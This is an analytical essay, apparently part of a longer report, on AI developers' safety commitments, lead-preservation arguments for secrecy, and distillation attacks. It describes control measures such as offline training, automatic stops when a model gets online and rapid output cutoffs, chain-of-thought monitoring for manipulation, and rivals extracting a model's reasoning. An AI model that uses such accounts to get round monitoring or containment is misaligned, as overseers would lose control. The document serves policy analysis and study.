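OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later listed the clause, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. But the clause didn't specify who would decide whether a rival was careful enough, or close enough to success.

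Anthropic was the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help, and in April 2026 it announced a model that OpenAI had not yet matched. OpenAI kept competing and released GPT-5.5 two weeks later. It could reasonably have said that a lead of a few weeks is very different from an even chance of building AGI within two years. But that same month, OpenAI published new principles without the promise, according to Euronews (2026). Altman had recently written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. If he is right, OpenAI shouldn't help any single project finish first, however careful it is. Still, OpenAI dropped the promise just as a safety-minded rival was pulling ahead, and there is no public sign that it ever considered the condition met.

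### The Preparedness Framework's rival clause

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." It set four conditions for doing so:

- it would rigorously confirm that the risks had actually changed;
- it would publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- it would assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
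- it would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's.

Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, according to Fortune (2025). The third condition makes some sense for misuse. If criminals can already get dangerous help from one model, a second model with similar abilities adds less danger than the first did. The condition makes less sense for loss of control, because a badly aligned model inside OpenAI is dangerous whatever a rival has released. And if every company had such a clause, the least careful one would set the standard, and the others would stay somewhere above it.

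A rival may already have met the condition in OpenAI's clause. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking, an open-weight model with roughly GPT-5.5's hacking skills was due by about November 2026. Users can often strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment it made under the clause and doesn't appear to have announced one, which suggests it hasn't made any.

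After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tightened its rules and paused internal work on Astra until the work met stricter security controls, as Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports. It did not wait for proof that the model had reached the Critical level in its framework. This is probably the best example of OpenAI acting on its framework even though doing so delayed its own work, but the attack gave it another strong reason to stop.

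Kanchwala reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (*OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). On 18 November, OpenAI published safety measures for three stages: research, internal use and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training now runs without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. These rules cover how OpenAI handles its own models, but they don't settle whether a careless rival could still lead it to relax its safeguards.

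### Anthropic's original promise

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The policy paired levels of dangerous ability with sets of safeguards. If a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to hold the model back, whether the company was ahead of its competitors or behind them.

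Anthropic mostly kept to the policy, but changed the rules when they became awkward. A review in 2024 found four small shortfalls. In one case, the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Anthropic judged that none of the four put its models' safety at much risk. In the next version of the policy, it extended the testing interval to six months, partly to avoid rushed testing.

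A more important change came in May 2025, when version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy stopped requiring its ASL-3 security measures to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. The company first applied its ASL-3 safeguards that month, to Claude Opus 4. They include protection against theft of the model and filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic argued that a jailbreak available to many users was more likely to lead to a biological weapon than theft by one of a few employees. The argument is sensible, but the company relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it. The safeguards were ready in time, so the promise never forced a pause.

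The next threshold, for AI that automates AI research, was harder to judge. Anthropic (2026) said on 10 February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". The company replaced the policy two weeks later.

### What version 3.0 promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of what other developers do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic declines to follow the recommendations unilaterally. Its remaining promises to delay, in an appendix on competitors, apply only to "highly capable" models, which it defines as those past the threshold for automated AI research.

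The first promise applies when Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has such a model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". A second promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case for its safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their precautions, and will delay until it can.

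| Anthropic's situation, once it has a highly capable model | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clearly ahead of everyone | To delay until it can show the risk is contained, or until its lead is no longer significant |
| Rivals are close, and all of them are demonstrably careful | To delay until its precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| Rivals are close, and at least one is not demonstrably careful | No delay |

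Anthropic has also promised to make a "significant effort" to match any better safeguard that a competitor introduces at a comparable cost, though it won't necessarily delay to do so.

The first row makes the lead-preservation argument company policy. Anthropic promises to be careful with the time its lead gives it, and to stop waiting when that time runs out. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly. The promise also covers development, so keeping it would use up Anthropic's internal lead, whereas withholding Mythos did not. The last row matters more in practice because it covers the situation that worries people most, a close race with at least one careless company.

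In April, Anthropic added that it could still pause when none of these promises required it to. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, keeps the promises unchanged and says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. This wording allows a delay but does not commit Anthropic to one.

### Who decides whether Anthropic is ahead

Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and the clause doesn't define one in weeks or months. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement.

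The wording makes it easier to end a delay than to begin one. To begin a delay, Anthropic needs clear evidence that no competitor is close, but it can end the delay once it stops believing that its lead is significant. Such evidence will be rare because companies mostly can't see one another's unreleased models. A promise like Anthropic's would not have applied in the earlier example where Developer A was unsure of its lead, because Developer A couldn't have said with confidence that its rival wouldn't catch up soon.

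Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of its risk report if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has been able to request a review in other cases. The reviewers look at the evidence and reasoning about risk, but the policy doesn't require them to check how far ahead Anthropic is. The board can change the policy after consulting the trust, as long as Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

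### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

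A second reason was that the old policy gave the company an incentive to underestimate its models. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that declaring a higher level of ability would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. This incentive was a concern because whether a model had crossed the automated-research threshold was becoming a matter of judgement.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old promise was never as firm as people thought. The policy had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that the company is responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast".

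Critics such as Calvin object that Anthropic gave up its promise to slow down even if its rivals did not. Karnofsky's point partly supports them. If Anthropic could always have revised the policy once a careless rival forced it to, it didn't need to revise it before that happened. Changing it early was at least honest, since a company that expects to break a promise shouldn't let people rely on it. But it also meant that Anthropic never had to explain, in a particular case, why it was going ahead without adequate safeguards.

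The new policy doesn't remove the bad incentive either. Anthropic already had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. It now also has a reason not to declare a significant lead, because declaring both would require a delay.

The second promise is a better answer to the critics. If a company is careful only when its rivals are, its rivals have a reason to be careful, which an unconditional promise doesn't give them. However, a single competitor with a highly capable model and no convincing safety case is enough to release the company from the promise.

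Anthropic has replaced some of its old rules with published safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met at least one of these goals almost three months early, having built an automated system for finding jailbreaks by 6 October. The company grades itself on these goals, and building a testing tool conflicts much less with staying ahead than pausing does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is still planning a policy on the speed of development itself, which is a more relevant goal.

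### Whether the lead clause has ever applied

Anthropic probably had a lead in the spring of 2026, but the clause didn't apply because the company had concluded that Mythos Preview was below the threshold for automated research. Anthropic still withheld the model from the public.

By autumn it was unclear whether a model had crossed the threshold. Under the July version of the policy, a model does so if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration". That means progress at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. Automation must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. METR's October estimate of Anthropic's speed may meet this definition, and Cotra thought it did.

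Even if Anthropic agreed, it would also have needed clear evidence that nobody else would soon have such a model. OpenAI's Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon were already out, so Anthropic could hardly have been sure that no rival was close, and the lead clause probably didn't require its six-week delay to pretraining. If this is right, the company's two clearest acts of caution in 2026 were both voluntary, and the clause has never taken effect. Anthropic has been more careful than its policy requires, but it could have ended either delay at any time without breaking a promise.

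In November, Amodei made a promise that doesn't depend on having a lead. He believes AI can be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Outsiders can only find out whether that condition has been met by asking him.

### Google DeepMind and the White House accord

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2024, ties safeguards to levels of dangerous ability, as Anthropic's old policy did. Google presents some of the measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only one company adopted them. Anthropic reasoned similarly in version 3.0 of its policy. Google doesn't appear to have announced any delay under the framework.

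On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
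2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent outsider checks them too.
4. A committee of independent directors oversees the process and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

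None of the four layers requires a company to hold a model back while it fixes a problem. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The duties are the same for leaders and followers, so no company can escape them by deciding that its rivals are too close. But they add little to what the most careful signatories had already offered. More than two weeks before the signing, for example, Anthropic had promised to admit outside evaluators.

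## What the record implies for keeping methods secret

Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a significant lead has probably never taken effect. A company that keeps its training methods secret in order to stay ahead is therefore mostly asking outsiders to trust that it will use the time well. The lead-preservation argument says that this kind of secrecy makes the world safer, which is true only if each of the following is:

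1. Keeping methods secret lengthens the lead.
2. The leader knows that its lead is longer.
3. It spends some of the extra time on caution.
4. That time makes a disaster less likely.
5. The reduction in risk is greater than the harm that secrecy does.

The record since 2022 gives some reason to doubt that secrecy produces long leads. The leading American companies publish little about how they train their models, and their leads since early 2024 have still been short. Bostrom noted that staff and interns take ideas with them when they move between companies. Spies can also infiltrate companies. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that somebody might take a job there under a false identity to reach its data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Soviet intelligence knew about the Manhattan Project when most of Congress did not. Leads might have been shorter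 still if companies had published everything, but nobody has measured the difference.

Secrecy can also hide a lead from the company that has it. In an earlier example, Developer A thought its rival was equally likely to be one, four or seven months behind. If every company became more secretive and the possible gaps became one, six and eleven months, A's expected lead would rise from four months to six, but A could still count on only one month.

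### The reasons companies have given

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* leaves out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and "the safety implications of large-scale models". The day after the launch, Sutskever said that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He expected that to change as models became more capable. OpenAI's founders had promised in 2015 to "freely collaborate" with others, and Sutskever now said they had been wrong.

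Sutskever gave much the same answer in a talk published as *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (Stanford eCorner, April 2023). The interviewer asked whether OpenAI had made its decision for safety or because it needed money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever said the field was in a "competitive phase", and that safety would one day be the obvious reason for keeping models closed. His example was an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, including doing the paperwork and hiring the technicians.

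Sutskever was worried about what other people might do with a powerful model. He didn't say that secrecy would give OpenAI time to be careful, and his argument doesn't depend on that. If a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, keeping it from that person is useful even if its developer uses its whole lead to move faster. OpenAI may also have thought that secrecy would preserve a lead it could use for caution, since it wrote elsewhere about the danger of a race, but it never spelled out that argument.

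Companies can also have reasons they don't mention. Some critics suspected that OpenAI hid its training data to avoid copyright lawsuits. Sutskever told Vincent that training data was technology, and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the model's size. He didn't reply when asked whether the company could rule out pirated material in the data.

OpenAI gave mixed reasons again in September 2024, when it released o1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. Users saw only a summary of this reasoning, known as the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) cites user experience, competitive advantage, and the hope of monitoring the reasoning for signs that the model is manipulating the user. OpenAI explained that it couldn't train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable if monitoring was to work, and that it didn't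 want to show users the unpolished reasoning. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, takes "competitive advantage" to mean stopping other companies from training their models on the reasoning. He was unhappy with the decision, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had disadvantages.

The monitoring argument is reasonable but doesn't strictly require secrecy. OpenAI could show the reasoning without training it to look good, though customer complaints would make that harder. It could also show the reasoning only to outside researchers, as it later did when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

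### Distillation

Even if a company keeps its methods secret, rivals can learn a good deal from its product. They can distil its model by training their own on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with more than 16 million Claude exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges, according to Anthropic, and when a new Claude model came out during its campaign, it switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

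Hiding a model's reasoning didn't fully protect it either. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. In response, Anthropic built tools to detect such traffic, tightened its checks on some types of account and shared warning signs with other companies. It was also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training rival models.

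Anthropic's main argument against distillation is that the copied models probably won't keep the original's safeguards. It adds that distillation undermines export controls, which are meant to preserve America's lead. In his October reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei wrote that distillation is generally "not a major threat to us commercially" but has worrying implications for safety and national security. In July, The Next Web (2026) had described Anthropic as the company whose business distillation had harmed most directly. Amodei knows his company's accounts better than a news site does, though he has reason to present its measures against distillation as a public service.

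If Amodei is right, stopping distillation does little for Anthropic's own lead. A company's lead is its distance from its nearest rival, and the companies Anthropic has accused are behind OpenAI and Google. Blocking them might lengthen the American lead over China, but an American company can use that extra time only if its domestic rivals slow down too. Amodei also sees a diplomatic use for a national lead. In the same reply, he defends export controls on chips because they let democracies negotiate safety agreements "from a position of strength". That benefit depends on governments reaching an agreement and doesn't require any company to delay anything.

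### Putting numbers on the argument

Three of the steps multiply together, and the costs come off at the end:

net benefit = (extra months of lead × share spent on caution × risk reduced per month) − costs of secrecy

The inputs below are all assumptions, chosen to show how the formula works. Suppose secrecy adds four months to a lead, and each month of caution reduces the chance of a catastrophe by half a percentage point. If the leader used all four months for caution, the chance would fall by two points. The table shows the net benefit, in percentage points, for three shares of the added time used for caution and three levels of harm from secrecy.

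| Share spent on caution | Costs of 0.2 points | Costs of 0.6 points | Costs of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.8 |
| 0.25 | +0.3 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| 0.75 | +1.3 | +0.9 | −0.3 |

When the share is zero, secrecy does harm whatever the other numbers are, unless it costs nothing. Otherwise, the sign changes where

share spent on caution = costs ÷ (extra months × risk reduced per month)

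With these inputs, secrecy breaks even if the leader spends 10% of the extra time on caution when the downsides of secrecy are small, 30% when they are moderate and 90% when they are large. Halving the number of extra months, or the value of each month, doubles the required share. With large downsides, that share would be 180%, so no amount of caution could justify the secrecy.

The formula treats months not spent on caution as harmless, but they may add to the risk if the leader uses them to build more dangerous models sooner. If each such month raises the chance of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the break-even share under moderate costs rises from 30% to about 42%.

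By the earlier rough estimates, OpenAI used about a quarter of its lead for safety work on GPT-4, and Anthropic used between a fifth of its lead and all of it when it withheld Mythos. If the drawbacks of secrecy are moderate, secrecy would be slightly harmful at OpenAI's share, and the result could be anywhere from −0.2 to +1.4 points at Anthropic's. Both estimates are for release delays. Anthropic probably used almost none of its lead to slow development during the Mythos delay, so an argument for secrecy based on the dangers of models inside the company looks much weaker.

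### What happens to an added month

The formula needs the share of the *extra* months that a company would spend on caution, which may differ greatly from the share of its whole lead. Suppose Developer A spends two months of a four-month lead on safeguards, and secrecy then lengthens the lead to six months. If A still stops after two months because the safeguards are ready, none of the added time goes to caution, even though A has spent a third of its lead on it. If A stopped only because a rival was about to catch up, it might spend both added months on caution.

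In the 2026 cases, the companies seem to have held back until their work was done rather than until their lead ran out. Anthropic kept withholding Mythos after GPT-5.5 had caught up in hacking, and OpenAI ended its pauses in training when it was satisfied with its repairs. A longer lead probably wouldn't have made either company wait much longer.

Leads may still be useful, since Anthropic might never have begun to withhold Mythos if OpenAI had already been selling something equally good. The first month or two of a lead may therefore matter much more than the fifth or sixth. If so, secrecy does much more good when it turns a tie into a small lead than when it extends a comfortable one.

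Commercial plans also affect how a company would use an extra month. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic also acknowledges in the prospectus, according to CBS News, that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Such a company could use extra time for evaluation, but the competitive pressure it described to investors is a reason it might not.

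### The costs of secrecy

Outsiders find it harder to examine a system when they don't know how its developer made it. After the GPT-4 launch, Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI told Vincent that people need to know what a model was trained on to judge where it will fail. He compared the problem to that of a self-driving car that had never been trained in snow. Sutskever partly agreed, saying that if more people studied the models, "we would learn more about them, and that would be good".

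Secrecy also keeps outsiders from making the models more capable, but it may slow safety work more than capabilities work. Besides correcting a developer's over-optimism, outsiders may put more of their effort into safety than the company would, Bostrom argues, because everybody benefits from safety. But he adds that safety researchers already share much of their work, so a general move towards openness would speed up capabilities more and leave less time to prepare.

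When a company keeps its safety methods secret along with everything else, those methods spread slowly, and its caution does little to make its rivals' systems safer. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* makes the same point about countries, arguing that if a state classifies a better way to detect deceptive AI, its adversaries will carry on with less safe methods.

Rivals who can't see that a company is being careful may also keep racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress can make a shared slowdown impossible to sustain. But this problem comes much more from hiding what a company is doing than from hiding how it does it. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) separates technical information, such as research papers, data and source code, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. A rival needs to know whether a training run has stopped, but not how the company would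 have carried it out.

Secrecy also has a political drawback. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* argues that it makes both loss of control and the concentration of power more likely. Openness can ease the worry about concentrated power, and Bostrom adds that developers who expect to share in the benefits have less reason to put speed ahead of safety. But a company that can return to secrecy at any time can't make a believable promise to share, so keeping that option loses some of the trust that openness was supposed to create.

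### Withholding methods from careless developers

Defenders of secrecy can answer that withholding a method also keeps it from developers who would use it without safeguards, a benefit the formula leaves out. This benefit doesn't depend on how the leader spends its time. If it were worth 0.7 points in the example with moderate costs, secrecy would come out slightly ahead even at a share of zero.

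The size of the benefit depends on what the company withholds. Anyone with a finished model's weights can run it immediately and can often remove its safeguards. A description of a training method is less dangerous because its reader still needs chips, data and skilled engineers. Krakovna similarly distinguished papers from code, since it is often hard to reproduce a system from the paper alone. She thought that releasing all the code for a human-level AI would be extremely unsafe, but that developers might publish the part that defines the system's objective, so that people could check it, and withhold the part that pursues it. This would be harder with today's language models, which get much of their behaviour from training data rather than a written objective.

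Amodei's position on open-weight models also depends on how dangerous they are, not on who has a lead. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and acknowledged that a ban would shield American companies. According to The Next Web, he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He cited biological weapons, where defenders might need years to respond to an attacker who, with a strong enough model, might need little time.

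### Publishing safety work and withholding the rest

Another reply, in line with Bostrom's advice, is that a company can publish its safety findings and keep only its capability methods private. This would keep most of the extra lead and avoid much of the harm from secrecy. If it reduced the extra lead from 4 months to 3.5 and the harm from 0.6 points to 0.2, the break-even share would fall from 30% to about 11%.

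Many methods improve both safety and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training then favours the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to help with dangerous requests, and also makes it a much better product. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* therefore places methods on a spectrum. It recommends publishing in full the tests, monitoring systems and tools for examining a model's internal workings, because these mostly help with safety. For mixed methods, it recommends removing the details that would improve capabilities, and accepting a small loss where that can't be done.

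It also claims that publishing alignment methods has no strategic downside, which is too strong. If A publishes a safeguard that B would otherwise have spent a month building, B may catch up a month sooner, which shrinks A's lead even though the safeguard does nothing for capabilities. This will often be better for the public on balance, because B's model now has the safeguard, but A may not think it justifies losing some of its lead.

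Somebody also has to decide which methods count as safety work. If a company decides for itself, it can withhold anything valuable by calling it a capability method. The essay proposes that an independent authority decide. Krakovna suggested that the leading companies agree on guidelines, though she noted how hard it is to verify what a company shares.

### Kinds of secrecy that survive a low share

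Even if companies spend little or none of an extra month's lead on caution, some kinds of secrecy remain easy to defend because their justification doesn't depend on the leader needing time.

| What a company withholds | Main safety reason | The case when little of the lead goes to caution |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a dangerous model | Others could remove its safeguards | Still strong |
| Working jailbreaks and unrepaired software flaws | Attackers could use them | Strong until somebody fixes them |
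| Methods for improving capabilities | The leader gets time, and careless developers get less help | Depends on how much it hinders careless developers |
| A model's raw reasoning | Rivals could train on it | Weak as a reason to refuse evaluators |
| Safety methods and test results | Usually none, apart from details that would help attackers | Weak at any share |
| Training pauses and internal use of models | Rivals might speed up if they knew | Weak as a reason to refuse evaluators or regulators |

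Capability methods are the hardest to judge. Withholding one may do some good if the developers it hinders are careless and couldn't soon find it themselves. It does less good if only close rivals with similar safeguards could use the method, and secrecy about training is usually aimed at those rivals. A company may still be entitled to protect a trade secret for commercial reasons, but it should then give those reasons, as Sutskever largely did in 2023, and not claim credit for safety.

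### What a developer should have to show

A company that says it needs secrecy to have time for caution is making a claim about its future behaviour, and it can provide evidence for that claim in advance. It could record how long it thinks its lead is, how much time secrecy adds to it, and what it will do with the extra time. Outsiders could check a specific promise such as "We will delay our next training run by half of any lead over two months", but not a general statement such as "Secrecy helps us to be responsible".

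After a release, the company could publish the dates and other records that outsiders need to work out what share of its lead it used for caution. Evidence that it waited longer when it was further ahead would be especially useful.

A company that withholds a safety method should also be able to say why publishing it would be dangerous, and somebody outside the company should see enough to weigh the benefits of secrecy against its drawbacks. OpenAI came close to offering this in 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* says the company planned to give further technical details to outsiders who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. The report didn't name the outsiders or commit OpenAI to publishing their advice. An evaluator with lasting access could do the same job today. It could also report whether the company had used its extra months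 as promised, without revealing the methods that had gained it that time.
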